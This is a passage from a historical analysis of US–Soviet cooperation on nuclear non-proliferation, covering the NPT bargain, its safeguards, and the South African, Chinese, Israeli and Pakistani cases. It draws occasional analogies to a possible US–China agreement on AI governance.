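Later events support this explanation. After the Cold War, Moscow withdrew its weapons from its allies' territory, American weapons stayed in Europe, and Russian criticism grew much sharper. Since 2014 Russia has claimed that NATO's arrangements violate Articles I and II. The ambiguity that made the treaty possible was useful to both governments only while both kept weapons on their allies' territory.

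### From identical drafts to signature

On 24 August 1967 the two delegations at Geneva presented identical drafts. They left the safeguards article blank because they had not agreed on inspections, which mattered greatly to the countries that would have to accept them. The Soviet Union offered a compromise a week later, but West Germany, Italy and Japan objected to it, according to the second part of the U.S. Department of State (2018) history. The negotiators had a complete draft in January 1968 and a joint one on 11 March. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

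The Soviet Union did not let the war in Vietnam stop its cooperation on non-proliferation, but it treated limits on the superpowers' own arsenals differently. When Johnson pressed for talks on strategic weapons in his last two years as president, Soviet leaders delayed them by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. So the separation of non-proliferation from other disputes, which Potter and Bidgood admire, was partly a choice Moscow made when it wanted an agreement badly enough.

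In August 1968, just before the two governments were to announce arms talks and a summit, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The invasion delayed the US Senate's approval of the NPT until the following year but did not undo the treaty, perhaps because the difficult bargaining was already over.

### Which came first, the interest or the bargain?

There is good evidence for both answers. The Gilpatric report favours the view that a common interest already existed, since the committee suspected in January 1965 that Moscow shared the American concern. The records of September 1966 also support this view. In them, Rusk calls the two countries' policies on non-proliferation "truly identical", and both men worry about delay. The Americans' willingness to rule out German control over the firing of nuclear weapons is further evidence, because it did not depend on Soviet pressure.

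Other documents suggest that the agreement depended on the end of the MLF. According to ACDA's history, Washington chose the MLF over the treaty in 1964, and Rusk questioned non-proliferation altogether later that year. The history also reports that Gromyko told Rusk Moscow would regard the MLF in any form as a "hostile act". The Soviet statement of early 1966 names the MLF as the main obstacle, and the Soviet record of that autumn links American interest in a treaty with the end of the MLF.

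One piece of evidence for a common interest is also weaker than it looks. Gromyko complained to Rusk that India's conditions might prevent a treaty, not that an Indian bomb would endanger the Soviet Union. This fits Nuti's emphasis, in his contribution to Maddux and Macdonald, on Soviet concern about West Germany. Rusk was more worried about India, Japan and Israel. According to Selezneva, he even sought permission in 1964 to offer Gromyko concessions on the MLF in return for help in keeping the bomb from China. The two governments wanted the same rule but had different countries in mind.

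The two readings can both be right. Suppose that in 1964 the governments would have ranked the possible outcomes roughly like this, with 1 as the best:

| Outcome | Washington | Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty that allows the MLF | 1 | 3 |
| The MLF and no treaty | 2 | 4 |
| A treaty that rules out the MLF | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 4 | 2 |

Both governments preferred a treaty to no treaty, whether or not there was a fleet, and in that sense they already had a common interest. But Washington would not give up the fleet for a treaty, and Moscow would rather have had no treaty than one that allowed the fleet. Once the allies and the Senate had made the fleet impossible, only the two outcomes without it were left. Both governments preferred the one with a treaty, so neither had to change its mind about proliferation.

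This ranking simplifies American policy, since ACDA would have put the treaty first and some of Rusk's colleagues were not sure they wanted one. Still, it explains why Washington sacrificed so little in the end. It gave up a force that most of its allies did not want and that Congress would not have armed. It still had to protect its relationship with Bonn, which is why the treaty never mentions alliances. Moscow's concession was probably the larger one by then, because it had spent years demanding that the treaty ban allied access to nuclear weapons in any form.

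By the mid-1960s both governments feared the emergence of new nuclear states, but this shared fear was too general to produce a treaty while they disagreed about which countries would count as one. The United States and China could have the same problem with AI. If the United States shared a restricted model with Japan or its NATO allies, it might see this as a way to discourage them from building their own, while China might see it as the kind of diffusion that an agreement was supposed to prevent.

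## What did other states receive for giving up the bomb?

Articles I and II settled what the United States and the Soviet Union would not pass on, but the treaty was of little use unless other countries signed it. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly asked for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The vote was 93 to none with five abstentions, according to *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* by the American negotiator Bunn (2006).

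The superpowers' own first drafts, a few weeks earlier, had offered other states very little. According to Timerbaev's *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), neither draft had an article on help with nuclear energy or a duty to negotiate disarmament, and both would have made the treaty permanent. Other states had to bargain for whatever they got on these three points.

### Inspection, and who would do it

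Article III mainly burdened the non-nuclear members, since only they had to accept safeguards. Bunn explains that the negotiators saw little hope of verifying the promise not to transfer weapons. If the treaty had existed before China's 1964 test, inspectors could hardly have established whether Moscow had secretly handed over a design. Inspectors could check reactors, so the safeguards applied to countries that had reactors but no weapons.

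The hardest dispute was with America's allies. Six West European countries, including West Germany, Italy and France, belonged to Euratom, a nuclear agency with its own inspectors. Moscow called this self-inspection and insisted on IAEA inspections. West Germany and Italy didn't want IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens, and Bunn adds that both were unsure they wanted to give up the bomb for good.

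In March 1967 the Americans suggested letting Euratom carry on inspecting for up to three years before the IAEA took over, but West Germany refused. Adrian Fisher of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed instead that the IAEA check Euratom's inspections, as outside accountants check the work of a company's bookkeepers. Timerbaev supplied the treaty wording, which let states reach agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". This allowed Euratom to negotiate for its members, although the treaty never mentions it.

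Neither delegation in Geneva had permission to write such a text, so each told its own capital that the other side had written it. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* reports a "Soviet compromise proposal" in September 1967, but by Bunn's account the two delegations had worked it out together.

Washington then had to persuade the Europeans to accept the idea. Schaetzel (1967), in *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a note to a Euratom commissioner, argued that the draft would let Euratom's members negotiate collectively. The members still wanted changes. The final version applies safeguards to nuclear material and not to reactors as such. Moscow accepted this because inspectors would have to visit the reactors anyway to check the material. Moscow did better on timing. According to the U.S. Department of State history, its negotiators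 could accept a transition of no more than eighteen months, and the treaty gives states eighteen months to complete their agreements once talks begin.

Euratom's members then put off ratifying until the IAEA had worked out detailed inspection rules they could accept, in the early 1970s. Bunn says this gave them enough leverage to protect Euratom's position. (He also remembers all of them except France signing on the first day. Timerbaev lists West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands among those that did not.)

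Countries outside Euratom got less. Many feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants or put them at a commercial disadvantage. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA too, except those directly linked to national security, and Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union accepted some inspection only in 1985. The IAEA could afford to inspect very few sites in nuclear-weapon states, so the offers addressed the complaint of unfairness but changed little in practice.

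### What the inspectors have to measure

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. A large power reactor discharges about 250 kilograms of plutonium a year in its spent fuel, so a significant quantity is about 3 per cent of a year's discharge.

Measuring to within 3 per cent is not good enough, because a theft would look like an ordinary measurement error. Suppose inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 8 kilograms are missing, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The missing amount then has to be at least about 3.3 times the standard error of their measurements, so the standard error can be no more than 2.4 kilograms, or about 1 per cent of the flow.

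Inspectors can avoid this problem at an ordinary reactor because the plutonium is inside fuel assemblies, which they can count, seal and film. If a year's discharge is 50 assemblies, each holds about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and someone diverting it would have to remove two. Light-water reactors, the most common type, also have to shut down to refuel. Mark Hibbs, in Squassoni's collection, notes that the IAEA safeguards more than 200 of them and has never concluded that anyone diverted plutonium from a safeguarded power reactor to make a bomb.

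Reprocessing plants are much harder, because they dissolve the spent fuel and leave no assemblies to count. Take a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year:

| | One reactor's yearly discharge | Large reprocessing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium per year | 250 kg | 8,000 kg |
| One significant quantity as a share | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Standard error needed to detect its loss | about 1% | about 0.03% |
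| Smallest loss detectable with a 1% standard error | about 8 kg | about 260 kg |

With the same 1 per cent error, enough material for more than 30 bombs could go missing from the plant in a year without the accounts reliably showing it. Inspectors can't rely on a yearly account, but they can check the accounts more often and monitor the pipework.

### Help with nuclear energy

Article IV of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* did not exclude these plants. It calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable" right and does not list the technologies covered. Bunn recalls that Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, and other West Europeans took the right to include enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Few countries could do either at the time, but some West Europeans already could, and telling the Germans to stop was "out of the question".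 The superpowers won West Germany's signature partly by accepting the technology that inspectors find hardest to check.

Poorer countries wanted help with civilian nuclear technology as well as the right to develop it. In their joint draft of August 1967, the superpowers mainly promised not to interfere. Mexico argued that countries giving up nuclear experiments should be legally entitled to the benefits of other countries' work. Italy went further, proposing that the nuclear powers regularly hand over some fissile material to the treaty's members. Neither superpower liked these ideas, but they made concessions in January 1968 and again during the General Assembly debate that spring.

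The result is a duty to "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, and to cooperate in developing nuclear energy, with regard for the needs of poorer regions. It sets no amounts and names no supplier. Still, according to Timerbaev, Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the ransom for the non-nuclear states' agreement was becoming excessive.

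Article V promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research costs. No country officially asked for such an explosion. The fallout was dangerous, and nobody found a convincing need for one.

### The promise to disarm

Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, first asked for a separate article on disarmament in March 1966. Timerbaev's history shows how the wording changed over the next two years:

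| Proposal | What it asked of the nuclear powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, March 1966 | A legal duty to end the arms race and to reduce and eliminate their stocks | Not adopted |
| Joint draft, August 1967 | Only statements of intent, in the preamble | Replaced |
| Mexico, September 1967 | Speedy negotiations on listed measures, including destroying all stocks | List dropped |
| Joint draft, January 1968 | Negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Kept, with changes |
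| Sweden, February 1968 | An early date, and a specific mention of *nuclear* disarmament | Adopted |
| Romania, early 1968 | Concrete measures within five years | Rejected |

Moscow told its Warsaw Pact allies in March 1968 that Romania's deadline would wreck cooperation on the treaty. In May, though, a Soviet diplomat asked the Americans whether they would accept a mention of limiting the development of nuclear weapons and eliminating all stocks. They objected, and he dropped the idea. It's hard to tell how serious he was, since Moscow could expect Washington to refuse.

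The remaining duty was to negotiate in good faith, which the nuclear powers could do for decades without reaching an agreement. But the other states could appeal to the treaty, and they did so at its review conferences. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 1995 ended without an agreed final document because members disagreed about whether the nuclear powers were keeping their promise. The main complaint was that they had not banned nuclear tests, a goal mentioned in the treaty's preamble.

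### A way out, and a decision after 25 years

Article X lets a member leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and explain what those events are. The superpowers took most of this from the 1963 partial test ban. They added the notice to the Security Council so that the Council could respond before the departure took effect, and kept this requirement despite objections from Brazil and Romania.

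West Germany and Italy also wanted an end date. In October 1967 Brandt suggested a five-year term, and Italy proposed a fixed period that would renew itself for every state that didn't give notice. The superpowers offered 25 years, after which a conference would decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

The 1995 decision on extending the treaty was the non-nuclear states' best chance to enforce Article VI. *The Nonproliferation Complex* argues that they could have renewed the treaty for only a limited time or demanded serious disarmament first. Instead they extended it indefinitely, without a vote, in return for agreed principles and a stronger review process. It also says that members could have let the treaty expire, but Article X didn't allow that, so the most they could have threatened was a short extension.

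The nuclear powers signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. After 1995, the non-nuclear states could still complain at each review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or leave it, but the nuclear powers no longer needed their votes to extend it.

### The votes of June 1968

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly approved the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to a United Nations table of resolutions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. India, France, Brazil, Argentina, Algeria and Spain were among those abstaining. Sweden and Nigeria were among the countries that voted in favour after criticising parts of the text.

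Many non-nuclear states had also asked who would defend them if a nuclear power threatened them. The UN Security Council answered with *Resolution 255 (1968)*, passed a week later by 10 votes to none. It recognised that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state, or the threat of one, would require the Council, and "above all" its nuclear-armed permanent members, to act immediately. It also welcomed the intention of "certain States" (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) to help any non-nuclear member of the treaty that was a victim of such an attack or threat.

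India abstained, with Pakistan, Algeria, Brazil and France. Azim Husain, India's disarmament negotiator, set out its objections in a secret note to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain 1968). He pointed out that an intention to help is not a binding commitment, and that the promise added nothing to the UN Charter. A veto could stop the Council from acting. The three powers would decide for themselves whether an attack or blackmail had taken place and how to respond. They had not promised to refrain from using nuclear weapons against countries without them. The offer also covered only countries that joined the treaty.

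A firmer guarantee would also have caused problems, since strictly non-aligned countries were reluctant to accept ties that looked like an alliance, as a speaker in the UN Security Council debate observed. The speaker called the resolution the best answer attainable at the time. Husain granted that the three powers had a point when they said they could go no further. He even advised against voting no, in case the resolution proved useful against China.

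### India's charge of discrimination

Husain listed India's four public objections to the treaty: it did not stop the nuclear powers from expanding their arsenals, had no purposeful link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear work in non-nuclear states, and imposed inspection only on those states. At Geneva he called the plan for nuclear powers to sell peaceful nuclear explosions to everyone else "atomic apartheid", according to *NPT@50*, a study from the Indian defence institute IDSA. India told the General Assembly that Article VI was an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it".

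In private Husain was less convinced. He wrote that India's complaint about arsenal growth was "purely tactical", since the treaty was about something else, and that India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions was scientifically untenable. He thought the complaint about disarmament was fair. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968), P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, nevertheless told India's delegate to put special emphasis on arsenal growth. Haksar also worried that China would not join the treaty, and called its intentions towards India "obviously hostile".

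IDSA concludes that India used idealistic arguments to disguise its national interest, including keeping the option of building a bomb, and that it had decided to refuse before it saw the joint draft of March 1968. The notes support the first point better than the second. Husain's note is dated 11 April, a month after that draft, so it shows only that India had made up its mind before the General Assembly debate. He also didn't want India to overplay the Chinese threat, partly because overplaying it might prompt the nuclear powers to offer better assurances and remove India's reason for staying out. No better offer the nuclear powers were likely to make would have persuaded India to sign.

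The treaty does treat states with nuclear weapons differently from states without them, but its defenders reply that the states without them gained too. Joseph Nye made this case in 1986. According to *The Nonproliferation Complex*, he thought unequal possession could be morally acceptable if the nuclear powers kept their weapons for self-defence, took special care to avoid using them, preserved other states' independence and reduced their reliance on the weapons over time. He believed that spreading the bomb more evenly, or trying to abolish it, would make nuclear war more likely.

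The gain is clearest between neighbours. Each might want a bomb, but both are worse off if both build one, and inspection lets each see that the other isn't building one. So the inspections required by Article III were a benefit as well as a burden, and the superpowers could provide that benefit without giving up any warheads.

This reply works well for two non-nuclear neighbours that both join the treaty. It does little for India, whose neighbour China already had the bomb, was allowed to keep it under the treaty, and had not signed.

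### What would the price be for AI?

The closest counterpart to Article IV would be access to advanced models or chips. Hosted access, where the model stays on its developer's computers, most resembles safeguarded nuclear supply, because the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw the service. Chips give the recipient more independence, which includes more freedom to build the systems the agreement was meant to prevent. Governments outside the two leading countries would probably prefer chips for that independence, which is also why West Germany insisted on its own fuel plants.

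In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, proposed a bargain of this kind called "Chips for Peace", after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use tools such as chip export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. O'Keefe envisioned the United States and its allies leading the group. If China stayed outside and supplied models on easier terms, the group would have much less to offer other countries.

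Other governments have since asked mainly for access to AI. India, which hosted the international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, made "democratising" AI resources one of its themes. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, warning that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China is one of the two leading AI powers, so the proposal was partly a bid for other countries' support. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military matters. These let smaller countries voice their views but don't provide them with computing power.

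None of these initiatives offers countries help in return for giving up a capability. Countries could demand a lot in such a trade, because anyone can already download capable open-weight models, and a deal that stopped future releases would take away something they have been getting for free. A neighbour's frontier model is also less frightening than a neighbour's bomb, so countries would gain less from mutual restraint. Biological misuse is the most likely exception, because every country gains if all the others keep dangerous help away from terrorists.

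The counterpart of Article VI would be limits on the leading states' own AI. Many governments have pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but limits on frontier models would be a far greater sacrifice for Washington and Beijing. The NPT suggests that most states might accept a vague promise if they wanted the rest of the deal, but that they should keep some leverage for later, as Euratom's members did by delaying ratification. In 1967 Timerbaev's Swiss counterparts objected to a permanent treaty because nuclear science was developing too unpredictably. That argument is much stronger for AI, where even five years would be a long wait for the first review.

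## Did cooperation hold when it was costly?

By the time Washington and Moscow signed the NPT, it required them to give up very little. Their cooperation faced a harder test when stopping a third party from getting nuclear weapons meant straining an alliance, losing sales or solving a problem for the other side.

### A test site in the Kalahari

In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that South Africa had built a nuclear test site. According to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), Brezhnev asked for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state. The Soviet Union sent similar warnings to Britain, France and West Germany. South Africa's apartheid government had refused to sign the NPT and was fighting Soviet-backed forces in Angola.

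The warning surprised the US government. On 8 August Warren Christopher (1977), the acting Secretary of State, told Carter that the United States had no evidence of a test site in the Kalahari Desert or anywhere else. The United States did know of an enrichment plant at Valindaba that could make enough highly enriched uranium for a small weapons programme.

Two days later, Christopher drafted a reply for Carter to send (*Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, 1977). In the draft, the United States agreed that the two countries shared "a special responsibility" for preventing new nuclear states, and asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout. It also complained that Moscow had made the accusation public, whereas the United States had avoided public comment when it raised sensitive questions in their private consultations on proliferation.

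American intelligence soon found the site. By 13 August Philip Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, a State Department memorandum, thought the Soviet claim was probably right, though he could not tell whether a test was imminent. He proposed these steps:

1. Warn South Africa that any nuclear explosion, even a "peaceful" one, would have the most serious consequences.
2. Ask France, the main supplier of South Africa's nuclear power programme, to join in requesting an inspection of the site.
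3. If South Africa refused, end all American nuclear cooperation with it.
4. Be ready to accept a dismantled site without a confession, provided South Africa also promised not to test, opened all its nuclear plants to inspectors and joined the NPT.

The State Department (1977) confirmed to the French foreign minister that the site looked like one for underground nuclear tests. *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha* (1977) explained the American evidence. Britain planned to make its own representations in parallel. A summary of the British file, *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023), mentions a "stormy meeting" at which South African officials denied the allegations.

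Washington wanted South Africa's assurance that it had no nuclear explosives, would not develop any and would never test one, and that the Kalahari site was not for testing them. By the end of August South Africa had denied any intention of building a weapon and promised not to test, according to records of the South African Embassy in the US (1977).

American officials did not believe all of this. In *Information Items*, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski (1977), passed on the State Department's forecast that South Africa would cancel or postpone the explosion but probably continue its weapons programme. The department thought South Africa would most likely stockpile devices secretly and leave other countries unsure whether it had them.

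South Africa's government moved its nuclear weapons work from civilian scientists to Armscor, the state arms company, which was better at keeping secrets, according to Robert Kelley's *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020). The country built one demonstration device and five complete bombs, and left another unfinished. Its first aim was to keep other countries unsure whether it had any. President F. W. de Klerk had the weapons dismantled after taking office in 1989. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993.

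The pressure stopped a test, but South Africa still built the bomb. According to The Independent, Armscor later confirmed that the government ended the 1977 preparations because international opinion had turned against it. But the pressure may have stopped only a rehearsal, since Kelley writes that the first device intended for the site in 1977 was a "cold" version made with natural uranium, which could not have exploded. A mechanical fault, which engineers discovered in about 1982, probably delayed the weapons more than the pressure did. South Africa had no usable bomb until 1988.

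The pressure also reduced American influence over South Africa. South African officials told Kelley and his fellow inspectors in 1993 that sanctions and broken American agreements, such as the research reactor fuel contract that Washington abandoned in 1977, had pushed them to act on their own.

Potter and Bidgood, in War on the Rocks, emphasise that Washington endangered its relations with South Africa, while Moscow risked exposing a spy in the South African navy. Washington needed South Africa's cooperation because Western governments were negotiating that week over the independence of Namibia, which South Africa controlled. But pressing South Africa also had advantages for Washington. An international conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos on 22 August, and the State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977) warned that without full and public assurances, Washington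 would find it harder to "forestall or moderate" demands for action against South Africa.

Moscow had even less to lose, because it had no diplomatic relations with South Africa. It also used the affair for propaganda. While Soviet diplomats were asking Western governments for help, the Soviet news agency TASS was accusing the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa build the bomb. The superpowers worked together effectively, but neither had to give up much to do so.

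### Losing sales

Supplier controls cost some suppliers more money than others. In the 1950s India was good at exploiting the competition among nuclear exporters that Gheorghe describes. Homi Bhabha, the head of its nuclear programme, visited Moscow while the Americans were arranging to supply a reactor, and Indian officials later told the Americans what the Soviets could offer. Washington and Moscow each wanted to supply India partly because each thought the other might do too little to keep it from building a weapon.

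The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the American response to India's nuclear test of May 1974. Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards, like Canada's, had been "lousy". He decided to bring together a few leading exporters privately instead of holding a large public conference. The State Department's *Memorandum to the Secretary of State from 'Talks on Reactor Safeguards'* (1974) sets out the proposals American officials prepared for Moscow that October. They included IAEA safeguards on exports and special restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can make fissile material.

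France was much harder to persuade than the Soviet Union. It had not signed the NPT and did not want to join what developing countries would see as a cartel. It agreed to take part after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, which let France block anything it disliked. Seven governments then began meeting in London in 1975. The guidelines they drew up that year, which the IAEA published in 1978, had three main parts:

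- a "trigger list" of items that members would export only under IAEA safeguards
- a promise of "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but no ban
- regular consultation, including about sensitive sales

The group left existing contracts to the governments concerned, including West Germany's deal with Brazil and France's with Pakistan. But France looked for a way out of its deal. In August 1977 its foreign minister told the American ambassador that France would propose redesigning the plant so that its product could be used directly only as reactor fuel. He thought Pakistan could hardly object without admitting that it wanted the plutonium.

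Moscow favoured stricter safeguards than France did, though Washington and Canada also wanted strong rules. In 1976 the Soviet news agency TASS criticised West Germany's nuclear sale to Brazil and a French sale to South Africa, according to *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023). The following year Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines mainly covered imports, so a buyer could keep inspectors out of plants it had built independently. *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of British records, indicates that most delegations supported the proposal but France did not. In April 1978 Soviet officials were still urging the British to secure agreement on it, according to *Pages 21-25 from FCO 66/1098* (2023).

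This is good evidence that Moscow meant what it said about proliferation, but poor evidence that it would make sacrifices to prevent it. The National Security Archive points out that the Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter. A rule that drove away customers would have hurt French and West German companies far more than Soviet ones.

The suppliers stopped meeting in 1978 because they could not agree on what to do next, including whether to require safeguards on all of a buyer's plants. They met again only after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, and then adopted the requirement for safeguards on all plants, as Britain and the Soviet Union had proposed.

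Gheorghe nevertheless calls the group "highly effective" and credits it with much of the slowdown in proliferation after 1975. South Korea is one of the main examples. Besides the American threats over its planned French reprocessing plant, Canada threatened to withhold heavy-water reactors. France agreed to withdraw its offer if compensated, and South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

But those were American and Canadian threats, made when the guidelines were only a few months old, and the Soviet Union had no obvious part in them. The group also didn't meet for most of the period in which Gheorghe finds that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell. The guidelines still mattered, because American officials could use them when they pressed other governments to block exports to Pakistan. Moscow may have contributed mainly by not taking the business that Western companies gave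 up. Washington could put pressure on French and Canadian exporters without worrying that a Soviet one would replace them.

### The two proposals about China

Twice in the 1960s one superpower asked how the other would react to action against China's nuclear programme, and neither got any help.

In July 1963 Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate the partial test ban. Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act to stop China from getting the bomb, or would accept American action. Although the Soviet Union had ended its nuclear aid to China and was quarrelling openly with it, Khrushchev showed no interest. Helping Washington attack another communist country would have badly damaged Moscow's claim to lead the communist world. China tested its first nuclear device in October 1964.

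By 1969 the positions had reversed. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that spring. In August Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The Nixon administration did not want to be involved and soon warned publicly that it would be deeply concerned if the conflict escalated. Nixon was already interested in better relations with China, which could help balance Soviet power. It is still unclear whether Moscow was seriously planning a strike or mainly wanted to frighten Beijing into border talks.

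These refusals are a problem for the shared-danger argument, which assumes that neither rival gains from a newcomer's weapons. In 1969 China's bomb worried Moscow more than Washington, and a China that worried Moscow was useful to Nixon. Still, both proposals involved bombing or something close to it, and either could have started a war. A government could reasonably refuse to take part in either and still agree to withhold nuclear exports.

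### Israel and Pakistan

The United States was more tolerant of new nuclear states that it needed or wanted to protect. In September 1969 Nixon met Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, at the White House. No official record of their agreement has been found, but historians have reconstructed it from later documents. Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one, and in return Washington would stop pressing it to sign the NPT. American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona also ended.

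Carter made non-proliferation one of his priorities, but he was careful with Israel too. In 1977 American officials worried that Israel and South Africa might be cooperating on nuclear weapons. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Nuclear Arsenal*, Prime Minister Menachem Begin denied it but evaded questions about other nuclear cooperation, and Carter decided not to push. Two years later an American Vela satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion. A White House panel concluded that the flash probably wasn't from a nuclear explosion. Critics inside the government thought the panel was a "whitewash", and many analysts still suspect an Israeli test.

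Pakistan is the clearest case of the Cold War getting in the way of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In April 1979 Carter cut off most American aid because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress let the Reagan administration waive the restriction on aid, and a six-year, $3.2 billion aid package followed.

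From 1985, American law allowed this aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so, despite growing evidence about the programme. Bush stopped in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The timing strongly suggests that the presidents had certified more because Washington needed Pakistan than because they doubted the evidence.

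Patrons did not always give in to their allies, though. South Korea depended on American troops just as Pakistan depended on American aid, yet Washington forced South Korea to abandon the French plant. Washington seems to have been able to press South Korea and still get most of what it needed from it, whereas no other country could easily replace Pakistan as a supply route.

### Why governments kept quiet

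The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that a government may hide another country's violation even when it wants the rules to survive. Exposing it could alarm the violator's neighbours and persuade other countries that cheating is common and will go unpunished.

Suppose five countries have stayed out of the nuclear race. The most nervous will build a bomb if it learns of one new nuclear state, the next if it learns of two, and so on up to five. None of them arms if intelligence agencies keep a single violation secret, but if the agencies reveal it, the most nervous country arms, then the next, until all five have the bomb. The outcome depends heavily on the most nervous country. If it would arm only after learning of two new nuclear states, revealing the violation would do no harm.

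The risk of a regional nuclear arms race could help to explain why the superpowers treated South Africa differently from Israel and Pakistan. Exposing Pakistan's progress might have provoked India, and an openly nuclear Israel would have put Arab governments under pressure to respond. None of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb, so publicity there carried little of that risk.

The argument for secrecy is also convenient for a government that does not want to act. If Washington had admitted what it knew about Pakistan's nuclear program, American law would have required it to end aid to Pakistan. Secrecy protected the war effort in Afghanistan, whether or not it helped non-proliferation. Governments also hide evidence to protect their intelligence sources and methods. In August 1977 the State Department deliberately left its intelligence on South Africa out of a draft statement,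 although TASS had already publicly accused South Africa of preparing a nuclear test (State Department 1977).

### Consultations, and what remains of them

US–Soviet cooperation against proliferation continued after 1982, when Nye worried that it was fading. In December of that year, American and Soviet officials began meeting every six months to discuss the IAEA, export controls, the NPT review conferences and countries that might be seeking the bomb. They kept meeting after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983, and after the Soviet Union walked out of talks on medium-range missiles that November.

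This is impressive, but meeting required little of either government. The meetings attracted little publicity and did not oblige either side to act against a friend. They continued while the United States was aiding Pakistan, and did not stop Pakistan's nuclear programme. But they could keep experts in contact until governments were ready to act together, and let each side check whether a suspicious foreign programme worried the other.

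Much of this cooperation has since disappeared. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* notes that Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and supported UN sanctions on North Korea. Russia now buys weapons from both countries for its war in Ukraine and resists pressure on either, making much the same trade as the United States did with Pakistan. The United States has also damaged trust, for example by withdrawing from the Iran deal in 2018 and launching air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

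New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It concerned the two countries' own arsenals, so its end did not directly loosen any rule against proliferation. But it had given their officials another reason to meet. Inspections and data exchanges had already lapsed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation of nuclear weapons". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no arms-reduction negotiations, which China has long refused to join. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious and said nobody would be forced to comply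 with it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials would stay in contact. If they start meeting every six months, that would restore roughly what the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1983. Such meetings would be worth having, but they would not show whether Russia would press North Korea or Iran.

### The cases compared

The superpowers cooperated best when neither needed anything important from the third party. When one did, it usually put that need first, though South Korea was the main exception. An agreement on AI would face the same difficulty. Washington and Beijing might easily act together against a criminal gang that both wanted to stop, but Beijing would find it much harder to cut off a Russian group, as would Washington to restrain an ally whose help it needed.

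| Case | Third party's patron | What restraint cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963 | Soviet Union, but they were falling out | Moscow would have had to turn on a communist state | Moscow refused, and China tested in 1964 |
| China, 1969 | None | Washington would have lost a possible counterweight and risked a wider war | Washington refused, and no strike took place |
| Israel, from 1969 | United States | Washington would have had to confront a close friend | Washington stopped pressing |
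| Supplier controls, 1974–78 | Varied by buyer | Western exporters lost sales, Moscow very few | Suppliers agreed guidelines, weaker than Moscow wanted |
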